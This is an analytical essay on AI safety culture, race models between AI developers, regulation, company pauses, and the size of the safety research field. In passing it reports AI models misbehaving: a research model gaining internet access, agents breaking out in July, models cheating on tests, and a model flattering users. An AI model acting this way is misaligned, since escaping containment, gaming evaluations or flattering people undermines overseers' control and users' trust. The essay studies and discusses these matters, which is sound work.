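Hopkins also warns against using culture to explain an accident. If investigators conclude that workers ignored the rules because the company had "a culture of casual compliance", they are only repeating that people ignored the rules. It is more useful to ask why they did so, because the answer may be something that can be fixed, such as poor supervision, bonuses that reward shortcuts, or procedures that nobody could follow.

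References to safety culture in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and a "broken" culture became a familiar explanation for disasters (Silbey, 2009, *Taming Prometheus*). Silbey makes the more political criticism that this kind of talk often shifts responsibility to the workers with the least authority, and that it treats an organisation as a community with shared aims when its members often have conflicting interests and very unequal power. Silbey suggests that competing centres of power within an organisation can make a technology safer, and wants researchers to study how.

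Both criticisms apply to AI companies. If a company releases a dangerous model because its managers' pay depends on growth, calling this a weak safety culture hides the reason. The 2022 list partly avoids the problem by naming incentives, budgets and competition separately. But a reader who thinks culture matters most might start by trying to change attitudes, and Hopkins's examples suggest changing behaviour first. When governments made seat belts compulsory, drivers buckled up to avoid fines. Buckling up became a habit, and people came to think it was sensible only after that.

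In another of Hopkins's stories, Shell was having a ship built in a South Korean yard and would not accept the usual number of deaths. Under its contract, if a worker died, the senior manager of that area would lose the job at once. According to Hopkins, behaviour in the yard changed immediately after a worker died and the manager was dismissed. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a culture can change quickly when powerful people have something to lose.

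### A model of the race

Competition may be the hardest pressure to remove, since no company can do it alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of it. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score,

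c − s,

wins the race. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. A larger µ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

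Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If either team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other does not, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so both teams have an incentive to cut safety.

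The temptation ends when a small cut adds as much risk as it gains in speed. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se more than letting the rival win. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to loss,

(ε/µ) × se = ε/n, so s = µ/(en),

as long as this is below 1. In the example, s is 0.5. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25, half of what they would get if both were completely safe.

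The result depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses safety s = c/2 in this example, because a weaker team has to take more risks to keep up. If every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team, so a close race is very dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
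|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity improves safety in every column. It helps more than cutting the number of teams from five to two, except when each team knows only its own capability. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. At the lower level of enmity, though, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own.

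More teams usually mean more danger, but they reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and trust each other, and favouring technical approaches in which skipping safety precautions saves little time. In 2013 they thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish benchmark scores and can try out each other's models, so they are much closer to the right-hand column.

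### Adopting a costly norm alone

A reader of the 2022 essay asked how a safety culture could survive competition between companies such as Google and Facebook, or between China and the United States, since any company that adopted one would fall behind a rival that spent more on capabilities. The race model supports this worry. Suppose two teams have settled at a safety level of 0.5, and one quietly moves to complete safety. It wins only 12.5% of the time, so its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

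If a rule requires both teams to keep their safety at 0.8 or higher, the chance of disaster falls to 20% and each team's expected payoff rises to 0.4. Both teams would vote for this rule, although neither would meet that standard alone. A company may therefore be sincere in calling for regulation even while it races as hard as it can.

The model also suggests that a team could reduce the risk by acting alone. Armstrong and colleagues did not include binding promises, but the model can easily be extended to allow them. Suppose the first team commits to complete safety before the second team chooses its safety level, and the second team believes it. The second team no longer has to cut many corners to win, so its best safety level is about 0.82. The chance of disaster drops to 12%. The careful team wins a third of the time and gets an expected payoff of 0.33, up from 0.25 in the race.

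A burdensome norm can be worth adopting alone if rivals can see it and are sure it will last. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot before ChatGPT's release did not meet these conditions, because Anthropic had made no public promise that a rival could respond to. A voluntary policy is also a weak promise if the company can rewrite it when a competitor gets ahead. Outside inspectors or a law would make it more believable.

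This answer depends on the model's possibly false assumption that the teams agree about the danger. A rival that thinks disaster is impossible has no reason to take precautions, however careful everybody else is. Persuading researchers and executives that the risk is real could therefore matter as much as changing their incentives, which is a reason to consider culture, as the essay does.

### Pressure and resources at OpenAI

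In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

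Leike complained about pressure to ship, computing power and culture, which are all factors on the 2022 list. The departures also drew attention to incentives. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists reported this, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. In June, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

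People who leave after losing an argument are not neutral witnesses, and these events don't show that any particular model was less safe as a result. Still, a promise of 20% of a company's computing power is unusually specific for a safety commitment, and the team that received the promise lasted less than a year.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people.

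Gray Swan's cheating figures, published a year after the grades, put the companies in roughly the same order as the grades did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least, and Grok 4.7, from the successor to xAI, cheated far more. This fits the view that a company's practices affect how its models behave, but four companies are far too few to establish it. Google DeepMind's models also differed from one another more than most of the companies did, which a company's practices cannot easily explain.

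### Rules for a changing technology

Hendrycks and Woodside include rules in their list but don't say what the rules should contain. Kolt and colleagues start from the same theory and make three recommendations to governments: regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, institutions should adapt as they learn, and the evidence needed to justify action should suit a system in which harm can spread quickly.

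The argument for acting early comes from epidemics. Closing a border can stop a disease before it has spread, when officials still know little about it. By the time they know more, closing the border may achieve nothing. The case for a strong measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

A small calculation shows when this holds. Suppose early tests suggest a fault in a widely used AI system, and there is a 10% chance that the fault is real. A precaution today would cause a loss of 1 unit, and full results will take four weeks. If the fault is real, the harm is 4 units now and doubles every week, reaching 64 units by the time the results arrive. Waiting then adds an expected 0.1 × 60, or 6 units of harm, much more than the 1 unit lost by acting now. If the harm instead grows by 1 unit a week, waiting adds only 0.4 expected units, and regulators should wait.

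Kolt and colleagues use this difference to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before anyone has proved a danger. In reply to critics who say the principle ignores the benefits of new technology, they argue that early action can pass an ordinary cost-benefit comparison when harm multiplies and the cost of precautions only adds up. The case for early action depends heavily on how closely an AI system is connected to others, because a fault in a stand-alone system will usually spread less than one in a system linked to power grids or markets.

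This argument about the direction of policy is sound, but Kolt and colleagues leave the most difficult part, setting thresholds for particular cases, to future work. Regulators would have to estimate how fast a harm will spread before they have seen it spread. Kolt and colleagues also recommend broad standards over detailed rules meant to cover every case. Broad standards are easier to adapt, but a company may find it harder to know in advance whether it is complying.

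Adaptable rules are also easier to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers and let agencies adjust many of the details. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act will be much harder to amend, although officials can update parts of it. Kolt and colleagues criticize the Act's definition of systemic risk because it covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm and so largely leaves out the unpredictable chains of failure that worry them most.

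California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If employees who work on catastrophic risks warn about a catastrophic danger, developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns.

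By the standards of Kolt and colleagues, this law does more to help the state gather information than to help it act. The state learns about incidents but gets no power to stop a training run or a release. The law's whistleblower protection is also fairly narrow. In the Friday release example, it would probably cover a tester whose job is to assess catastrophic risks, but perhaps not an engineer on the product team who noticed the same thing.

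### Pauses and proposals to slow down

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its AI development, which a company in the race model has little reason to do alone. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

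*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI then made. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for a tester to show that it is dangerous.

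A company can write a weak safety case as easily as a weak explanation of an accident, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it and whether they can reject it. The other measures resemble the engineering controls that Dyreborg and colleagues found most effective. For example, removing a model's internet connection keeps it offline even when the team is tired and behind schedule.

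The pauses are also evidence against a simple reading of the race model. In the model, a disaster happens only once, at the end, and smaller accidents along the way do teams no harm. Real companies can lose customers, staff and political support after an incident, so they have some reason to be careful even while racing. But eleven days is a short time, and nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for six months while its rivals carried on.

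Dario Amodei has proposed rules for all the leading companies, though he opposes a general pause. After calling for a slowdown in September, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

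The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If a new generation now takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could make each one take a third to a half longer, assuming the company could do little useful work on the next model during the wait. The power to block training is the kind of early intervention that Kolt and colleagues want and that California's law does not provide.

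David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December 2026. He meant that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The charge is hard to dismiss because, in the race model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster. It also raises the profits of the teams that remain, so honest and self-interested companies can both want fewer competitors.

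Which companies the law would favor depends more on its details than on its supporters' motives. Risk assessments cost about as much for a small company as for a large one, so without an exemption they would be a heavy burden on newcomers. The waiting period would fall mainly on companies that already have the strongest models, which is an odd thing for them to want if their only aim is to stay ahead. It would also matter who appoints and pays the evaluators.

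On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

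Companies cannot keep to a shared limit unless they can check each other's AI models, so the agreement requires them to publish figures on those models. In the race model, however, publishing such figures can make an uncontrolled race more dangerous, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. It would be safer to agree on the limit first and publish the figures afterwards.

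### Norms, incidents and law

Some of these changes began as norms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for managing severe risks by mid-2024, before any American law required them to. California later made such plans compulsory for large developers, which was probably easier because the biggest companies already had them. Hendrycks and Woodside had this sort of diffuse influence in mind. The earlier norm very likely helped bring about the law, though nobody can trace the law to a particular meeting or essay.

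OpenAI made its most concrete changes after something went wrong. It promised to test for flattery after releasing a model that flattered people, dropped its agreements with departing staff after bad publicity, and cut its training off from the internet after a model got online. People already knew about the general problem in each case. For example, researchers had been writing about how to contain a powerful AI for more than a decade.

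Whether a company learns from incidents depends partly on its norms. At Moerdijk, Shell learned nothing from several warnings from its other plants. A company needs people who notice an incident, can report it without losing their jobs, and have enough authority to stop the work. Competition also matters, and probably helps explain why more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development, rather than asking only their employers.

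The evidence so far comes from a few companies over a few years, and mostly from their own accounts. It fits the essay's claim that many factors matter, but gives less support to its emphasis on culture. Most changes in company behaviour that outsiders could see came around the same time as an incident, a press report or a law. Attitudes may change after behaviour does, as in Hopkins's seat belt example.

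## The size and make-up of the research field

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to change who works in AI, as well as the pay, rules and habits that affect people already in the field. More capable safety researchers would help indirectly, by solving problems nobody has listed yet and by training others, even if nobody could credit them with preventing a particular catastrophe.

They cared most about the top AI researchers, because experiments on the most advanced systems are so expensive that a small group of people will decide which ones to run. In 2022 they thought most top researchers had little sympathy for safety. They wanted to win some of them over, especially in China, and to help safety-minded researchers become top researchers.

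They doubted that money would win researchers over. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, all still held university posts in 2022, though companies would gladly have paid for more of their time. Warnings could backfire, especially from people who had contributed little to machine learning. As with safety culture, they put their hopes in interesting, well-defined problems and the funding to work on them. Their evidence about money is thin, since Hinton and LeCun also worked for Google and Meta, and three famous scientists may not be typical of the field.

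### Counting people

One person estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on other safety work, such as policy. The same person's estimates for 2025 were about 600 and 500. By these estimates, the technical group doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, and the other group grew fivefold.

The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that work on AI safety, then visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on it. This method misses people who do safety research at organisations with no safety label, including many in universities and in China. It also undercounts some organisations that are listed. One university centre appears with 10 people, although a member counted about 18. Other errors inflate the count. For example, one organisation is on the technical list twice, with 10 people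 in one row and 40 in another.

Some of the growth outside technical research is real, because governments have set up new bodies such as the European AI Office, which was founded in 2024 and accounts for 50 people. But a Cambridge institute counted as 25 people in 2025 was conservatively estimated at 5 in the discussion of the 2022 figures, and one of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Part of the fivefold increase may therefore come from more generous counting.

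Safety staff at companies are the hardest to count. The 2025 lists include 25 people at OpenAI, 10 of them on governance. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, put the number at about 200 for OpenAI and about 373 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined. OpenAI probably didn't hire 175 safety staff in six months, so most of the gap must come from different definitions of a safety job. Even by Olson's count, safety staff made up only about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

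### Counting papers

A classification finished in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety (work on advanced AI and on models that don't do what people intend); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

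| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose about 21-fold between 2022 and 2026, to 999. The conferences grew 2.4-fold over the same period, so if safety had kept its 2022 share, there would have been about 115 safety papers in 2026.

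These figures leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is also fuzzy. But a constant error rate could not produce the rise. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of ordinary papers as safety, these errors would account for every safety paper in 2022 but only about an eighth of those in 2026.

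An older, often-quoted estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is that only 2% of AI research is about safety. Semafor first reported it, along with shares of 5% for American papers and 1% for Chinese ones. ETO counts any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, bias and fairness. ETO would count a paper on whether a loan-scoring program treats ethnic groups equally as safety research, while the same paper would fall under ethics and fairness in the conference classification.

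Despite its broader definition of safety, ETO finds a smaller share because it divides by a much larger set of articles. That set covers English-language AI articles of every kind, from thousands of journals and conferences, and ends in 2023. The difference between ETO's 2% and the current 8.3% therefore does not show that safety's share has quadrupled.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also found rapid growth, with about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023 and the yearly number rising by 312%, or roughly fourfold. Safety's share of AI research stayed small because the whole field was growing too. The field more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. At those rates, safety's share would only roughly double.

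ETO's growth figure may be too high. ETO trained the program that recognises safety articles using keywords and other clues, including the year of publication. If the program learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, its results would show some growth even if there were none.

In the most recent ETO data, the number of safety articles with a Chinese author grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States, though the American total was still larger. Hendrycks and Woodside would have welcomed this, but ETO defines safety so broadly that the growth may reflect an interest in reliable products more than worry about catastrophe.

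### What researchers think

A survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning gives some idea of opinion in the wider field (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who agree with this don't dismiss the risks, but they aren't committing to much. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least 21% must have agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 42% thought artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

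Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to appear in sufficiently advanced AI, so quite a few people accept the idea without being familiar with the term.

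Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the research. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry about the risks may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them about the dangers of technology, and their opinions barely changed. About 22 people per passage remained at the end, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

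The larger problem is the sample. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. People already interested in safety were probably more likely to answer. The 78% amounts to about 87 people, or 8% of those emailed. Nobody can measure the change in opinion between 2022 and Field's survey, because there is no matching survey from 2022 and Hendrycks and Woodside gave no figures for their impression.

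Better evidence about the top of the field came in July 2026, in the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories, all employees of companies that build advanced AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

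Who signed matters more than how many did. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Anthropic's chief science officer and chief executive. They belong to the small group that Hendrycks and Woodside described as having the power to set research directions. Even if most of that group was unsympathetic in 2022, several of its most powerful members no longer are.

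The statement is less useful as a guide to wider opinion. The Decoder points out that it does not call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. Someone who wants to stop next month could sign it, and so could someone who only wants the option to stop. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the first day's list and OpenAI employees another 29%. The signatories included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. At most about one in ten employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, based on Olson's staff count, although people may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing.

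The timing may also have helped, since OpenAI had disclosed its agents' July break-out only a week earlier (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

### Why interest grew

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who worked on alignment before it was popular, described in 2026 how the field's view of it had changed. He had expected scientists to find alignment fascinating because it raises new and fundamental questions, and was surprised by how few did. In his account, the field began to take alignment seriously because its methods turned out to be useful. GPT-3 could do a great deal in 2020, but getting it to do what users wanted took skill, and methods such as RLHF solved much of that problem. Within a few years, researchers who had dismissed alignment accepted it as a core technical problem, though they usually did not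 accept that misalignment threatened human existence.

Krueger describes the fear of extinction as a separate and slightly later change. In 2021 and 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had saw what language models could do and began asking him how they should respond. This was before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and before Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public in 2023. Krueger initiated a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so he had some reason to credit public warnings with the change. He attributes much of it to usefulness instead, which makes his account more credible. Still, the account is one person's memory, and worried colleagues were more likely to seek him out than indifferent ones.

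The topics of the conference papers partly support him. About 40% of the safety papers are on alignment training, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards, all of which a company needs to sell a chatbot. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. If fear of an AI takeover had driven the growth, there would probably be more of these. But those topics are young, and people who work on them often publish elsewhere. Interpretability, the largest topic with 657 papers, also has less obvious commercial value.

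The dates also fit an explanation based on ChatGPT's release. The share of papers on safety rose only from 1.0% to 1.5% in 2023, then nearly tripled in 2024. Papers usually reach a conference several months after submission, so 2024 was the first year in which most of the work could have begun after the release. The jump also followed Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and yearly totals can't separate the effects of the two events. An explanation based on ChatGPT is compatible with one based on the methods' usefulness, because most people learned from ChatGPT that the methods were useful.

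There is weaker evidence that deliberate field-building, such as grants and training programmes, directly caused the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available (16%) had such a link. Most of the new authors came from outside the community that had been trying to recruit people to the field.

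Still, 150 papers is thirty times as many as five, and outsiders may use problems and tests that insiders wrote. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The programme could hardly have created that demand by itself, but without it and others like it, many applicants would have had nowhere to learn. Field-building and outside events probably multiplied each other's effects.

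This history only partly supports the essay's advice on recruitment. Interesting problems had been available for years and attracted few people. RLHF gave researchers a definite task with a measurable result, which is close to what the essay recommended, but much of the recruitment happened because companies needed RLHF. Hendrycks and Woodside seem to have been right about who can deliver a warning, since Hinton and Bengio had clearly contributed a great deal to machine learning.

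### Does a larger field make AI safer?

Progress per person usually falls as a field grows, because the first researchers to arrive take the most promising problems. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a 175% increase in researchers, from 400 to 1,100, raises progress by about 66%.

A shortage of experienced people makes this worse. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in the field, but it is unusually selective, and the field would struggle to absorb 80% of all fellows. Most fellows are junior and need supervision, and organisations have trouble finding senior researchers to provide it, so many hire only people who can already work alone. Experienced operations managers are also scarce,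 and only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. An extra research manager may now do more good than several extra researchers, just as adding a fixed amount to the smallest of several numbers increases their product the most.

Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. Suppose 3% of conference papers in 2022 were relevant to safety, but only a third of their abstracts made this clear. If the topic then became fashionable and the other authors began to mention it, the measured share would triple from 1% to 3% without any change in the research. A language model that reads only titles and abstracts would have trouble detecting this. Relabelling on this scale would leave most of the rise to 8.3% unexplained, but nobody knows the true scale.

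### Drift and insularity

Hendrycks and Woodside worry that research might drift from its purpose. This worry becomes more serious as newcomers arrive, because newcomers may settle for *proxy goals*, such as a better score or another accepted paper. Krueger describes a similar problem, in which alignment entered the mainstream in a version that left out the risk of extinction. He fears a period in which alignment works well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough to make it safe. Ngo has a related complaint, that safety research has sped up AI development, but drift would waste effort even if it didn't speed up development.

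The falling share of papers with links to safety organisations is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove drift. University groups without these links may care just as much about catastrophe, and research can help whatever its authors' motives. The people who classified the conference papers wanted to score each one for its relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this poorly. Human judges can also disagree about it.

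Members of the older safety community, by contrast, share a purpose but may not get enough criticism. An article in Transformer describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose researchers often live with, date and fund one another. One donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article acknowledges. Many researchers publish on the community's own forums because conference publication takes months. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

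A group of researchers quoted in the article compares research on AI scheming to the study of ape language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity led scientists astray. Safety researchers who expect AI models to scheme may likewise see scheming too readily. The group wants stronger evidence because it takes the risk seriously.

Even the figures on the field's growth come partly from inside it. Semafor reports that the Georgetown centre behind the 2% figure had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Field carried out the survey while on an AI safety fellowship, and an AI safety training organisation gave a grant for the conference classification. These ties are a reason for outsiders to repeat the work, but they don't make the results wrong, and few other people would have collected the data.

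Outsiders could correct the community's insularity, and insiders could remind newcomers what the research is for, but only if the two groups read and criticise each other's work. One proposed way to find out whether they do is to check who cites whom. If papers from safety organisations mostly cite one another, the field has grown without the two groups mixing.

### Telling growth from progress

Headcounts and paper counts measure effort. To measure progress, researchers would need tests whose difficulty stays fixed while methods change. For example, a developer could train several models with hidden faults and ask independent teams to find them, some using tools from 2022 and others using today's. If the teams with today's tools found many more faults in the same time, that would show the research had produced better tools. The teams should not know which faults to expect, and the test should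 include some models without faults to measure how often teams report faults that aren't there.

Better safety tools can still leave the world less safe if AI use grows faster than the tools improve. Suppose AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and monitors catch 90%, so 100 get through. A few years later monitors catch 95%, but there are more agents and they attempt 10,000 such actions a year. Now 500 get through, five times as many as before, even though research has halved the share that monitors miss.

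Companies hold most of the data for a comparison of this kind. Anthropic has published some of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The computing figures would show if a safety team had plenty of staff but too little computing power to run its experiments, which a headcount would miss. Anthropic chose the measures and reported on itself, but it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures. If other companies published the same measures every year, outsiders could see whether oversight was keeping up with the agents.
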